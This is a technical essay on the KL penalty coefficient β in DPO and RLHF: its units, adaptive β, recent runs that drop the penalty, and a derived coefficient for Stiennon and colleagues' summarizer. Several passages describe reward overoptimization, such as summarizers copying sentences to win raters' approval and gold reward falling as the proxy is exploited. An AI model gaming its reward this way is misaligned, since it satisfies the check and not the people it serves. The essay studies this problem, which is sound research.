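In DPO, β is measured in log-odds per nat. The reward that DPO implies for an answer is β·ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training fits this reward to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which rewards are in log-odds.

With a small coefficient, the loss therefore reaches its minimum only after very large changes in probability. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 7. At β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. Training usually stops well before that, which helps explain why Rafailov and colleagues found that models of different sizes moved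 very different distances at the same β.

The shared unit is also a reason to use the same β in DPO and in reinforcement learning, as *REBEL* did. A reward model trained on comparisons produces log-odds too, so both methods have the same target policy at the same β, unless someone rescales the reward model's scores.

*$\beta$-DPO* (2024) replaces the fixed coefficient with one that changes during training. The earlier formula for normally distributed errors, β = σ/√(2·KL), supports the general idea of varying β, because prompts with noisier comparisons have a larger σ and so need a larger β. A single value for the whole dataset is therefore too loose for some prompts and too strict for others. Setting β by this formula would require an estimate of σ for each prompt or batch.

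### Training without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues cite two projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. Hu and co-authors used PPO with rule-based rewards, and their models' reasoning kept improving with scale. Yu and co-authors removed the penalty from GRPO-style training on long chains of reasoning, and argued that a large divergence from the starting model need not be prevented if it supports better reasoning. Lambert shows a similar run with OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million answers, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then wandered, which Lambert calls a healthy shape.

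These runs still restrain the model, but they measure its distance from a recent version of itself. In PPO and GRPO, the model samples a batch of answers and then trains on them. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set percentage, often 20%, relative to the version that sampled it. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two versions have drifted too far apart. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 both do this, while DPPO estimates the divergence directly because the probability ratio for a single token is a noisy measure of it.

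Lambert attributes the change to practical problems. Agents that use tools may take 20 or more turns per task, and the software that generates their answers can differ slightly from the software that trains them. The model then learns from answers that differ slightly from those it would have given. In the TMax experiments, training was stable below 5 turns and became increasingly unstable above 10. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe does not include one.

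Limiting the KL divergence of each update doesn't cap the total distance from the starting model. Suppose that each update shifts a bell curve of scores by 0.0001 nats. After 1,000 updates in the same direction, the model is 100 nats from its starting point, a million times the divergence of one step. The number of updates and the learning rate determine how far the model goes, so early stopping limits the distance in place of β.

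Sampling from the model itself also provides some restraint, because training can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Lambert cites Shenfeld and co-authors, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those closest to the original model in KL. This is an empirical finding and doesn't bound the error.

### Do checkable rewards explain the change?

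Lambert attributes the smaller role of the KL penalty to checkable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. A program can check the answer to a math problem against the known solution, so the proxy nearly matches the true objective. In the game from the first section, the adversary cannot exploit a proxy with no error, so the best β is zero.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) supports this explanation because it keeps the penalty for a task that is only partly checkable. It trains agents to operate graphical interfaces and rewards actions that match a human demonstration. A match is reliable evidence of a good action, but an action that doesn't match may be equally good. The paper argues that limiting the KL at each step limits how far the agent's behavior can shift. For example, if the divergence at a step is at most 0.02 nats, the probability of any set of actions changes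 by at most 10 percentage points. This is a reason to keep the penalty, but it doesn't determine the coefficient.

Checkability is only part of the explanation. *GUI-Libra* says that many projects dropped the penalty for efficiency, since computing it requires running a second model on every answer, and GLM-5's developers dropped it because they wanted faster improvement. A check can also be wrong, as when a program passes its tests but fails in cases they don't cover. Dropping the penalty is riskier when the proxy is an ordinary reward model, as in Wang and colleagues' runs, where the gold reward peaked and then fell.

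### What a derived coefficient would have been

Stiennon and colleagues describe their recipe in enough detail to compare the error their KL penalty protected against with the error their data could have missed, a calculation nobody made. They shifted the reward model's scores without rescaling them, so one point is still one unit of log-odds. At β = 0.05, the penalty's ambiguity set allows an overestimate of 0.05·ln 1000, or 0.35, on a type of summary that the base model writes once in a thousand times. They trained reward models on up to 64,000 comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand involves such a summary, 64 of them do, and the detection formula for human comparisons gives an unresolved gap of 0.64. The penalty therefore protected against an error only about half as large as the one the data could have missed.

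Allowing for the whole gap requires a coefficient of 0.093. With an effective spread of 0.3, that would have kept the summarizer about 5 nats from its starting point instead of 18. Covering a type of summary that appears once in 10,000 comparisons requires a coefficient of 0.22, which reduces the distance to about 1 nat. The designers must decide how rare an error they want to guard against before they can calculate the coefficient.

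It would also have meant giving up a good deal of summary quality. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time at 18 nats, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger without this training. The errors that the comparisons could have missed were evidently less severe than the worst case, at least on the summaries people saw. The best practical argument for tuning by results is that a sweep measures the errors that actually occur. But a sweep takes a lot of compute, since fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model once took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues also ran their sweep with an earlier reward model.

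A sweep can also correct only for errors that its judges notice. The summarizers of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences because this was a quick way to confirm accuracy, and warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. If those raters had also chosen β, they would probably have favored the value that produced the most copying.
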